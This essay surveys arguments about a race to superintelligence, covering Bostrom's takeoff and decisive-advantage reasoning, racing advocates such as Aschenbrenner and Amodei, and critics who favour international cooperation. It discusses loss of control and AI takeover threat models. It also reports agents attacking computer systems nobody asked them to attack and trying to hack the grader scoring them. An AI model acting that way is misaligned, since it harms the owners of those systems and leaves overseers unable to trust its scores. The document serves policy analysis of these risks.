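# The race to superintelligence as an argument for international cooperation on AI

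## Intelligence explosion, decisive advantage and Bostrom's account of the race

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might get so far ahead of everyone else that it could dominate the world. A government that believes this has reason to hurry and to distrust any agreement that a rival could secretly break. But it also has reason to want an agreement, because the rival can reason the same way and the technology may be dangerous to whoever builds it.

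Writers who start from this predicament variously recommend winning the race, calling it off by treaty, deterring anyone who tries to win it, or ignoring the prize because they think no lead would be worth so much. The argument they accept or dispute rests on a claim about how fast AI could improve, made half a century before Bostrom's book.

### Good's machine that designs machines

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He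 concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was hopeful when he wrote this. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1970, as Bostrom records in a note, Good was writing about the risks and calling for an association to deal with them.

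The passage gives a reason to expect each machine to build a better one, but not to expect the steps to come quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that designs its own successor may still take years to do so, and progress can level off. The passage also treats humanity as a single inventor. If there are several inventors who fear one another, it matters a great deal who finishes first and by how much.

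### How fast: effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom approaches the first gap with a schematic formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, and is higher when a given gain requires more effort. Neither has agreed units, and Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative". It is useful for separating two ways progress could become fast, since recalcitrance could drop or optimisation power could grow faster than recalcitrance does.

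Bostrom gives several reasons to think resistance might be low around the human level. One is that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a brilliant one. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are close together, so an AI that took decades to reach the first might pass the second within weeks. Another is that a working system could draw on unused resources, which he calls overhangs. Its owner could buy more computers to run more copies, and twice the money would buy roughly twice as many. The system could also learn by reading, and a machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

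The reserves are the weaker part of this case. A commentary in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online reading-group discussion of the chapter, objected that developers had probably already used up the spare hardware and text, and that each could give only a single boost. Later practice supports the point about text. Developers now train language models on a large share of the internet, so a system that reaches the human level will have learned from that text long before.

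The argument therefore depends mostly on effort, which comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world (whose published research and better chips the project can use), and the AI system itself. The system's share is tiny at first. As it improves, it takes on more of the work, and people invest more money and talent because the results look promising. Eventually it may contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, each improvement in its capability also increases the effort going into the next improvement.

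Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays at a constant level k and the system supplies all the effort, so optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. The formula becomes dI/dt = I/k, and capability grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. In the second case, recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I as the system improves. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort c gives dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. At the crossover, the system's own effort matches the outside effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just short of 18 months after the crossover, the system is a thousand times more capable, and at 18 months the curve goes to infinity. Physical limits would stop any real system before that, and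 Bostrom offers both curves as illustrations.

Early readers doubted that effort produces progress so dependably. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, collects some of their objections. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, as human brains may have. Both objections matter because a feedback loop accelerates only if effort grows faster than difficulty, and the formula cannot show which grows faster. Researchers have since tried to measure this with models of self-accelerating research.

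Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so nations that feared an arms race would have time to negotiate treaties, design enforcement and try again when something failed. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, long enough for governments to use their existing institutions and surveillance systems but not to build new ones. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and only preparations made before it began would help.

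Bostrom judges a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he concedes that nothing in history has transformed the world that quickly. Even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. If he is right, governments that wait for proof of a takeoff before opening negotiations will start too late.

### When the front-runner wins

Rivals would fear a rapid takeoff only if it could put someone else far ahead. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination". A country with a faster-growing economy or better drones than its rivals does not have such an advantage as long as they can still resist.

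To judge whether the leading project would gain a decisive advantage, Bostrom compares its lead over the next project with the duration of the takeoff. Suppose the lead is a few months. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will finish its takeoff before the next project's begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will ever be overwhelmingly ahead. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

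For a sense of typical lags he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
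| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The lags run from one month to five years, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. These are rough figures from a single rivalry, and they depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with the Soviet test of 1955, which Bostrom describes in his notes as the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. The Soviet Union had tested a device with some fusion reactions in 1953, and if that test counts, the lag is about nine months. People could also dispute when one AI developer has caught up with another, because developers release software in instalments and rival systems are good at different things.

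Followers in these races often had help from spies and published research, and simply knowing that something can be done also helps. Bostrom accepts that copying holds a leader back, but doubts that it does so however far behind the follower is. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered by the riders ahead. A follower that far behind may lack the equipment or understanding to use the leader's discoveries. A leading AI project might also leak less than a human organisation, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. However, Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a thief could carry off an early AI system on a memory stick.

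How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two months, a six-month lead is three doublings, which makes the leader 8 times as capable. If capability doubles once a year, the same lead is half a doubling, and the leader is about 1.4 times as capable.

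The ratio can also grow during the race without either side slowing down. If two projects are six months apart on the second of Bostrom's curves, where growth itself speeds up, the ratio is about 1.3 when the leader reaches the crossover, 2.3 a year later, and about 8 five months after that.

Bostrom illustrates this with a takeoff that lasts one year. A project takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach "strong" superintelligence, which he defines as vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. The leader is again six months ahead. When it finishes, the follower is halfway through its own takeoff and needs three more months to reach the crossover. Both projects were in takeoff at once for half a year, but only the leader has a superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks it could now disable the other project.

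The example assumes its most important step, that a large lead in capability gives a decisive advantage. Strong superintelligence is by definition so far beyond everything else that its victory looks assured. But we cannot tell from the doublings whether a system 8 times as capable as its nearest rival, on whatever scale one uses, would let its owner defeat a state with nuclear weapons and a large army.

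### From advantage to singleton

An actor can have an advantage without using it. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a world democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) stresses that a singleton need not mean that a small group captures the future, since many people's wishes could still shape what it does.

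A project that could form a singleton might not do so, because human organisations have reasons to hold back. They value each extra unit of wealth or land less than the last, so a state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of expanding it tenfold. People are also cautious about irreversible acts without precedent. Conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty may then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Conquest is also expensive, which is one reason the United States did not use its few years of nuclear monopoly to establish world rule.

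Bostrom thinks a large enough technological lead would weaken most of these restraints. He imagines a nation that could disarm all others at the press of a button, hurting nobody and damaging almost nothing, or persuade the world's populations to lay down their arms. An AI in control of itself might have even fewer restraints, since it need not be averse to risk and would have no factions. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a sufficient advantage would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton.

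The politics of the race require only a weaker claim, that a rival government cannot rule out the leader seizing the world. A leader that will soon be far stronger has no obvious way to commit itself in advance not to do so.

It also matters who would hold the advantage. The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates the book's argument as numbered premises, in which the AI itself ("some superintelligent agent") holds it. Governments may be more afraid of a foreign state with an obedient AI. These fears lead to different policies, because a government should fear its own laboratories as much as anyone else's if the AI is the likely winner, but only its rival's if AI stays obedient, in which case building superintelligence first looks like the safe choice. Bostrom's word "project" covers both cases, and much of the later disagreement comes from readers who picked one of them.

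Bostrom's argument is about projects, but it also bears on states, because governments would probably nationalise any domestic project they thought was close to takeoff, and might steal, buy or destroy a foreign one. They could do this only if they saw the takeoff coming. When Bostrom wrote, intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard, but he expected this to change once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near.

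### What racing does

In Bostrom's account, a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no actual rival. The Allies built the atomic bomb as quickly as they did partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one.

The first harm is that the racers take less care. Bostrom describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each decides how much to invest in safety rather than speed. A team's performance is its capability, which includes luck, minus a penalty for its precautions. The best performer wins, and the less it invested in safety, the more dangerous its AI is. If all the teams are equally capable, the one with the fewest precautions wins. In that case, it is a Nash equilibrium for every team to invest nothing in safety, meaning that no team could gain by changing its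 choice alone.

In the model, teams cut fewer corners when the result depends more on capability and less on how many precautions they skip, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. Extra competitors increase the danger, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and less to lose by gambling. The danger falls when teams have a stake in one another's success. More surprisingly, the expected risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. That knowledge could show a leader that it had time to spare, but teams that find themselves nearly level take more chances. This complicates proposals for inspection, which would let each side check whether the other was keeping an agreement but might also reveal how close the contest was.

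*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, points out that if precautions had only drawbacks, nobody would take any even without rivals. A winner has to live in the world that its AI creates, so a team that ignores safety may gain nothing by winning. Many versions of the model therefore predict some safety, but less than everyone would like. The same guide includes a reply from Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability are so separate in practice. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. These are fair objections to the prediction that teams take no precautions in equilibrium. They are weaker objections to the prediction that racing reduces safety, at least for precautions that take time.

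Bostrom's 2017 paper gives an example of such a precaution. Suppose the last part of the work on controlling an AI takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do it and still finish first, but one with a month's lead may be overtaken by someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe version of the system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A long lead therefore gives the leader time to be careful, but it also gives everyone else reason to fear what the leader will do at the end of it.

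The second harm is conflict. In a contest where the winner takes everything, the side that is falling behind may attack rather than wait for defeat. The leader can foresee this and may strike first. Even a limited strike on an AI project could start a larger war, and the strike might fail if the host country had taken precautions against it. Races between companies would involve much less direct destruction, but in Bostrom's view they could be almost as bad overall, because most of the expected harm comes from competitors taking fewer safety precautions. Hostility also discourages rivals from sharing ideas about how to control the systems they are building.

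Bostrom favours collaboration because it would ease each of these problems. The parties could slow down, invest more in safety, share what they learn about control and avoid fighting. He adds that a broad project would probably spread the gains more widely, giving the parties less to fight over. If the takeoff is fast and there has been no extensive collaboration beforehand, he expects a single project to go through the transition alone and become a singleton. In that case, the states' refusal to share control would leave all of it with one party.

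Collaboration would still be hard to achieve. Bostrom notes that if a country believes it can succeed alone, it will be tempted to try, and that a country in a shared project may suspect its partners of passing the results to secret programmes of their own.

### Two dilemmas

How hard it would be to reach an agreement depends on what each side would do if it knew the other had stopped. Game theory has names for the two main possibilities.

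In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Promises of restraint cannot hold without enforcement, because each side gains by racing even when it is sure the other will not.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, but to race if the other races. Good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough to sustain an agreement, since a side that has it no longer wants to cheat.

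The bare safety model, in which precautions only slow a team down, is close to a prisoner's dilemma. The possibility of loss of control, meaning that advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it, makes winning worth less. If the danger is great enough, a state would be foolish to race ahead of a rival that has stopped, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Two governments can agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about which dilemma they are in, because one thinks loss of control is likely and the other thinks it is remote, or because one values dominating the world more.

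### The chain of premises

The argument from Good's machine to an international agreement has eight premises. Bostrom's book deals mostly with the early ones and supports the last one least. In his review, Brundage complained that it had few concrete suggestions for bringing about cooperation.

1. AI systems will become able to do the research that improves AI, and progress will then accelerate sharply in an intelligence explosion.
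2. The acceleration will be quick compared with the lag between the leading project and the next, and followers will not close the gap by copying, theft or sabotage, so a lead of months will become a large lead in capability.
3. A large enough lead in capability will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The holder, whether a state or the AI itself, might use that advantage to form a singleton, and others cannot rely on a promise that it will not.
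5. Governments will come to believe premises 1 to 4 while the outcome is still open.
6. That belief will drive them to race, with fewer precautions and a greater danger that one side attacks the other.
7. The race endangers all the racers, the eventual winner included, so each side would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.
8. States can devise an agreement under which each can check that the others are holding back and none can gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and they therefore have good reason to seek one.

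## The case for winning the race

One can accept the first seven of these premises and reject the eighth. If superintelligence would let its first owner control the world, and the temptation to cheat would break any agreement to hold back, then a democracy's best course is to build it first, with enough of a lead to be careful.

### A lead to win with and to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a series of online essays in June 2024. His example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress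 into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would become a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons.

He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find missile submarines, tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is quick, he thinks a lead of months could be enough. All of this is conjecture, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. But a government that finds it plausible has a strong reason to avoid falling behind.

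The case for winning the race is stronger if the winner might otherwise be a dictatorship. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that robots obedient to one leader would remove that check, and that AI could watch every citizen for disloyalty, so a regime that won the race might never fall. He says he does not know what the right values are, and his argument does not depend on democracies having better ones. He wants to preserve societies that can notice their mistakes and change course.

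Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety. He extends Bostrom's argument about individual developers to countries, saying that a country two years ahead can stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to work on control without losing its lead, while one two months ahead will press on. Bostrom worried about the fear that a long lead causes, but Aschenbrenner hopes to use that fear as leverage.

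He thinks an early treaty is fanciful. Any government worried enough about AI to restrain itself would also see that it might never recover from falling months behind. In his view, Cold War arms control lasted because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could upset the balance by cheating and rapidly building more. An agreement to hold back on superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where the first to cheat gains everything. He therefore wants the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would promise China and others not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, much as states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

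### The race in American policy

Similar ideas reached the US government within months. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating. The recommendation included no safety condition and no plan for what to offer China afterwards.

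In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The administration proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. It also wanted federal experts to test leading models for national-security risks. The plan describes the prize mostly as the power to set global standards, along with the economic and military benefits of having the largest AI industry. A government can want all of that without expecting an intelligence explosion, so talk of a race in official documents is weak evidence that officials believe Bostrom's premises.

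### Keeping ahead while slowing down

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given the most detailed recent versions of the argument. Anthropic's paper *2028*, released in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

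The two futures differ in access to computing power, or compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese models remain close to American ones because Chinese laboratories use smuggled chips, rent computers in foreign data centres that American export law does not reach, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the United States and its allies stop this, it argues, they may be able to "lock in" the longer lead. It put the lead in May at several months or more but gave no calculation of how many months closing the loopholes would add, so the figure of 12 to 24 months is best read as a target.

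The following month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made the military argument more strongly than Aschenbrenner had. He imagines a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with, for example, 10 million working on strategy and 10 million on weapons research. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Taken literally, this comparison implies about five centuries of weapons development in three years, more than ten times Aschenbrenner's rate, and Amodei does not explain how he arrived at it.

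By September, Amodei also wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

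Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others can check its promises. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei would have the democracies slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because a China that pulled ahead could "militarily dominate democracies".

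Amodei wants an extra year or two. But in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If they may slow down only by the size of their lead, they can gain a year at most, and will then have no lead left. To gain more time, the United States must either stretch its lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei is trying to do both. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeats that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and asks Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls.

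### Dominance or a bargain

People who agree that the United States must lead can still disagree about whether it should ever slow down. The commission and the Action Plan treat leading as the goal. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the same side and praises President Trump's instincts on the subject. In this view, slowing down out of caution gives the competitor time to gain ground.

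Aschenbrenner and Amodei value an American lead partly because the United States can use it in bargaining. Anthropic likewise holds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. It also objects to the word "race", because there may be no point at which one side has won for good.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer China different terms. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave its government alone. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the coalition would "contain and outcompete" regimes that did not. To join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the means by which, according to Anthropic, it keeps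 power.

### Ahead in what, and by how much

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never specifies the lead he wants to protect. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A leaderboard lead may vanish with the next release. Bauschard thinks a lead becomes dangerous when it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter, such as cyberattacks that the other side can neither detect nor recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not directly supply.

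The objection is valid but limited, and the race's advocates have partly accepted it. Anthropic lists four fronts: model quality, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It concedes that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them better. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would soon design the factories and the drones too. His reply concerns the later stages of an intelligence explosion and does little to show that a six-month lead today matters much.

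*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies by measuring the American lead in compute instead of the lead in research. The research lead is a few months, which a rival can erase by copying, but the compute lead is about 9 to 1 and would take years to close. More compute speeds up research, because AI systems do more and more of the research and need chips to run on. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is only about the square root of the compute advantage, because each extra chip helps less than the one before. Compute that isn't used for research can go into using AI. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything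 else (8.5 units against 0.5).

If this is right, a country can give up some months of its lead and regain them later. Parrack's case depends on the export controls holding, and on American companies being able to use their chips about as effectively as China, even though they compete with one another and China could pool its chips.

### Why a rival would wait

Bostrom warns that the side falling behind may attack, and Bauschard cites a 2025 report from the research group FP Analytics that describes how China might do so. According to the report, if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

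*Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine the positions reversed, with China's public models about six months ahead, informants reporting rumours of far better ones nearing completion, and Beijing refusing to discuss AI governance. The thought experiment is effective because most of the arguments for an American lead also give China reasons to stop it. The paper concludes that pushing to win would be a catastrophic blunder for the United States even if American superintelligence stayed docile and in the right hands.

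Aschenbrenner expects enormous incentives for a first strike early on, and he wants to offer the rival a deal partly to head off a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once an American victory was certain, and the rival has most reason to attack before then, while an attack could still work. Once victory was certain, the rival would have to rely on America's word. An earlier deal would reassure the rival more, but by his own argument it would be unstable.

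Amodei's offer does come earlier, and the first Chinese responses were hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips and widen the American lead. The two aims can coexist, since Washington signed arms-control treaties with Moscow while restricting its access to Western technology. But those treaties left the two sides roughly equal. China would have much less reason to agree to a slowdown that froze it in second place while export controls pushed it further back.

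### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

The promise to trade speed for safety had its first real test in November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions. No particular incident forced the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

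Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. In Lifland's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. These forecasts are highly uncertain, but they suggest that delaying a product is different from slowing the research behind it.

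One company also cannot use up a country's lead on its own. If Anthropic waits, its American competitors can carry on, and the country's lead over China may not change at all. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, and it needs government help. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the September essay, but asks why the industry should police itself and points out that the essay author's own company was winning at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also pushes its competitors to move faster.

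Some precautions would barely reduce an American lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of proposed safety laws at 1 to 2% of a training run, which would reduce an advantage in compute from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. This is a good answer to the objection that mandatory testing would let China win. The estimate does not cover precautions that take time, like the six-month pause Aschenbrenner has in mind. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and therefore wants to seek an international agreement first and race only if China refuses.

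Parrack doubts that slowing down would lose so much time. Accidents had already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release, which set it back weeks or months, so a steadier pace might turn out no slower. But all of these calculations assume that the leader keeps control of its models. If China can steal them or reproduce them by distillation, it can close most of the gap overnight. Parrack warns that the leading American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and would use part of the time gained by slowing down to fix that.

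## The case that the same fear calls for cooperation

Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat the danger of superintelligence as a reason for the United States to build it first, with enough time to be careful. Their critics accept much of what they say about its power but conclude that no state should race to build it. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims: that some AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the country could build such an AI soon, and that trying to build it is still the best option once other countries have reacted. Someone can believe the first three and reject the last, because an arms race can leave even its winner worse off than if nobody had raced.

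Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the last claim most systematically. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of racing without endorsing either. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, one large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. The usual argument for racing fails if either assumption is false. If both are true, a racing state has to survive an attack by its rival, then keep control of its AI, and then avoid domination by whoever commands that AI at home.

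### An attack before the finish

Like Bostrom, Katzke and Futerman expect a rival that is falling behind to consider attacking before the superintelligence is finished, perhaps hoping that a limited strike will not lead to nuclear war. They consider three ways the racing state might avoid an attack, and find a problem with each. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it is not racing either, and the leader loses its main reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, but other states can watch its data centres, electricity use and supply chains. The rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the contest is close and the leader has no spare months for safety, which was Aschenbrenner's main use for a lead.

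Spying adds to the problem. Stealing the leader's work would erase the lead, but a rival that can't steal it has one less alternative to using force. Moving the project to a single guarded site makes theft harder but makes the project easier to destroy in one strike.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

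A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A state that was losing ground might let machines make more of its nuclear decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. Even a false belief that AI could find and destroy the other side's nuclear weapons might make either side quick to fire.

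These accidents could happen even if superintelligence gave neither country a decisive advantage. Mateusz suggests that if the two countries raced anyway, they might end up in something like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and perhaps with AI systems controlling some of them. Doubting that superintelligence would be decisive is therefore a poor defence of racing, because the race would still carry much of the danger without the benefit.

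### Why a decisive AI would be hard to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence is decisive, losing control of it is both worse and more likely, though they do not estimate how likely. It is worse because an AI that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

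The argument that losing control is more likely depends on speed. Katzke and Futerman agree with Bostrom that gradual progress would let followers keep up, and they add that rivals would see what was coming in time to spy or interfere. A lead is therefore likely to be decisive only if capability rises too fast for anyone to respond, probably because AI is doing the research. But then the developers would have very little time too. Methods that control one system may fail on one many times more capable, and the developers would have to find new ones almost at once.

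This step does the most to turn the racers' premises into an argument against racing, but it allows exceptions. A country that kept its rival short of chips for a decade might pull ahead gradually and openly, if the rival did not dare to attack. Katzke and Futerman concede that this is possible but think it less likely. A race is also unlikely to have the dangers of war and loss of control both at their worst, because a slow build-up gives the rival more time to attack, while a fast one gives the developers less time to keep control. A takeoff lasting months could still carry a substantial risk of both.

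Experts disagree about how likely an advanced AI is to seek power. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Amodei notes, for instance, that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. Incidents like these show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

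Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and, eventually, to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Amodei now gives much the same reason for slowing down.

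Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. In a simple model they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a safety range, which covers the AI it could develop or use safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built. Tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of progress and audits for hidden goals can show that the frontier is about to leave the safety range, but a developer that is afraid to fall behind will carry on anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may underrate these warnings a little, since a test can expose a fault that engineers can fix without stopping, and publishing failures might lead other developers to slow down. Still, warnings would be less useful to a developer that keeps racing the more serious they were.

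### Who would control the winner's AI

The obedient robots that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would be just as useful to an American president, general or company head who wanted to seize power. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. To prevent this, the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out how to build and govern such a system takes public oversight, which a hurried and secret project would not allow.

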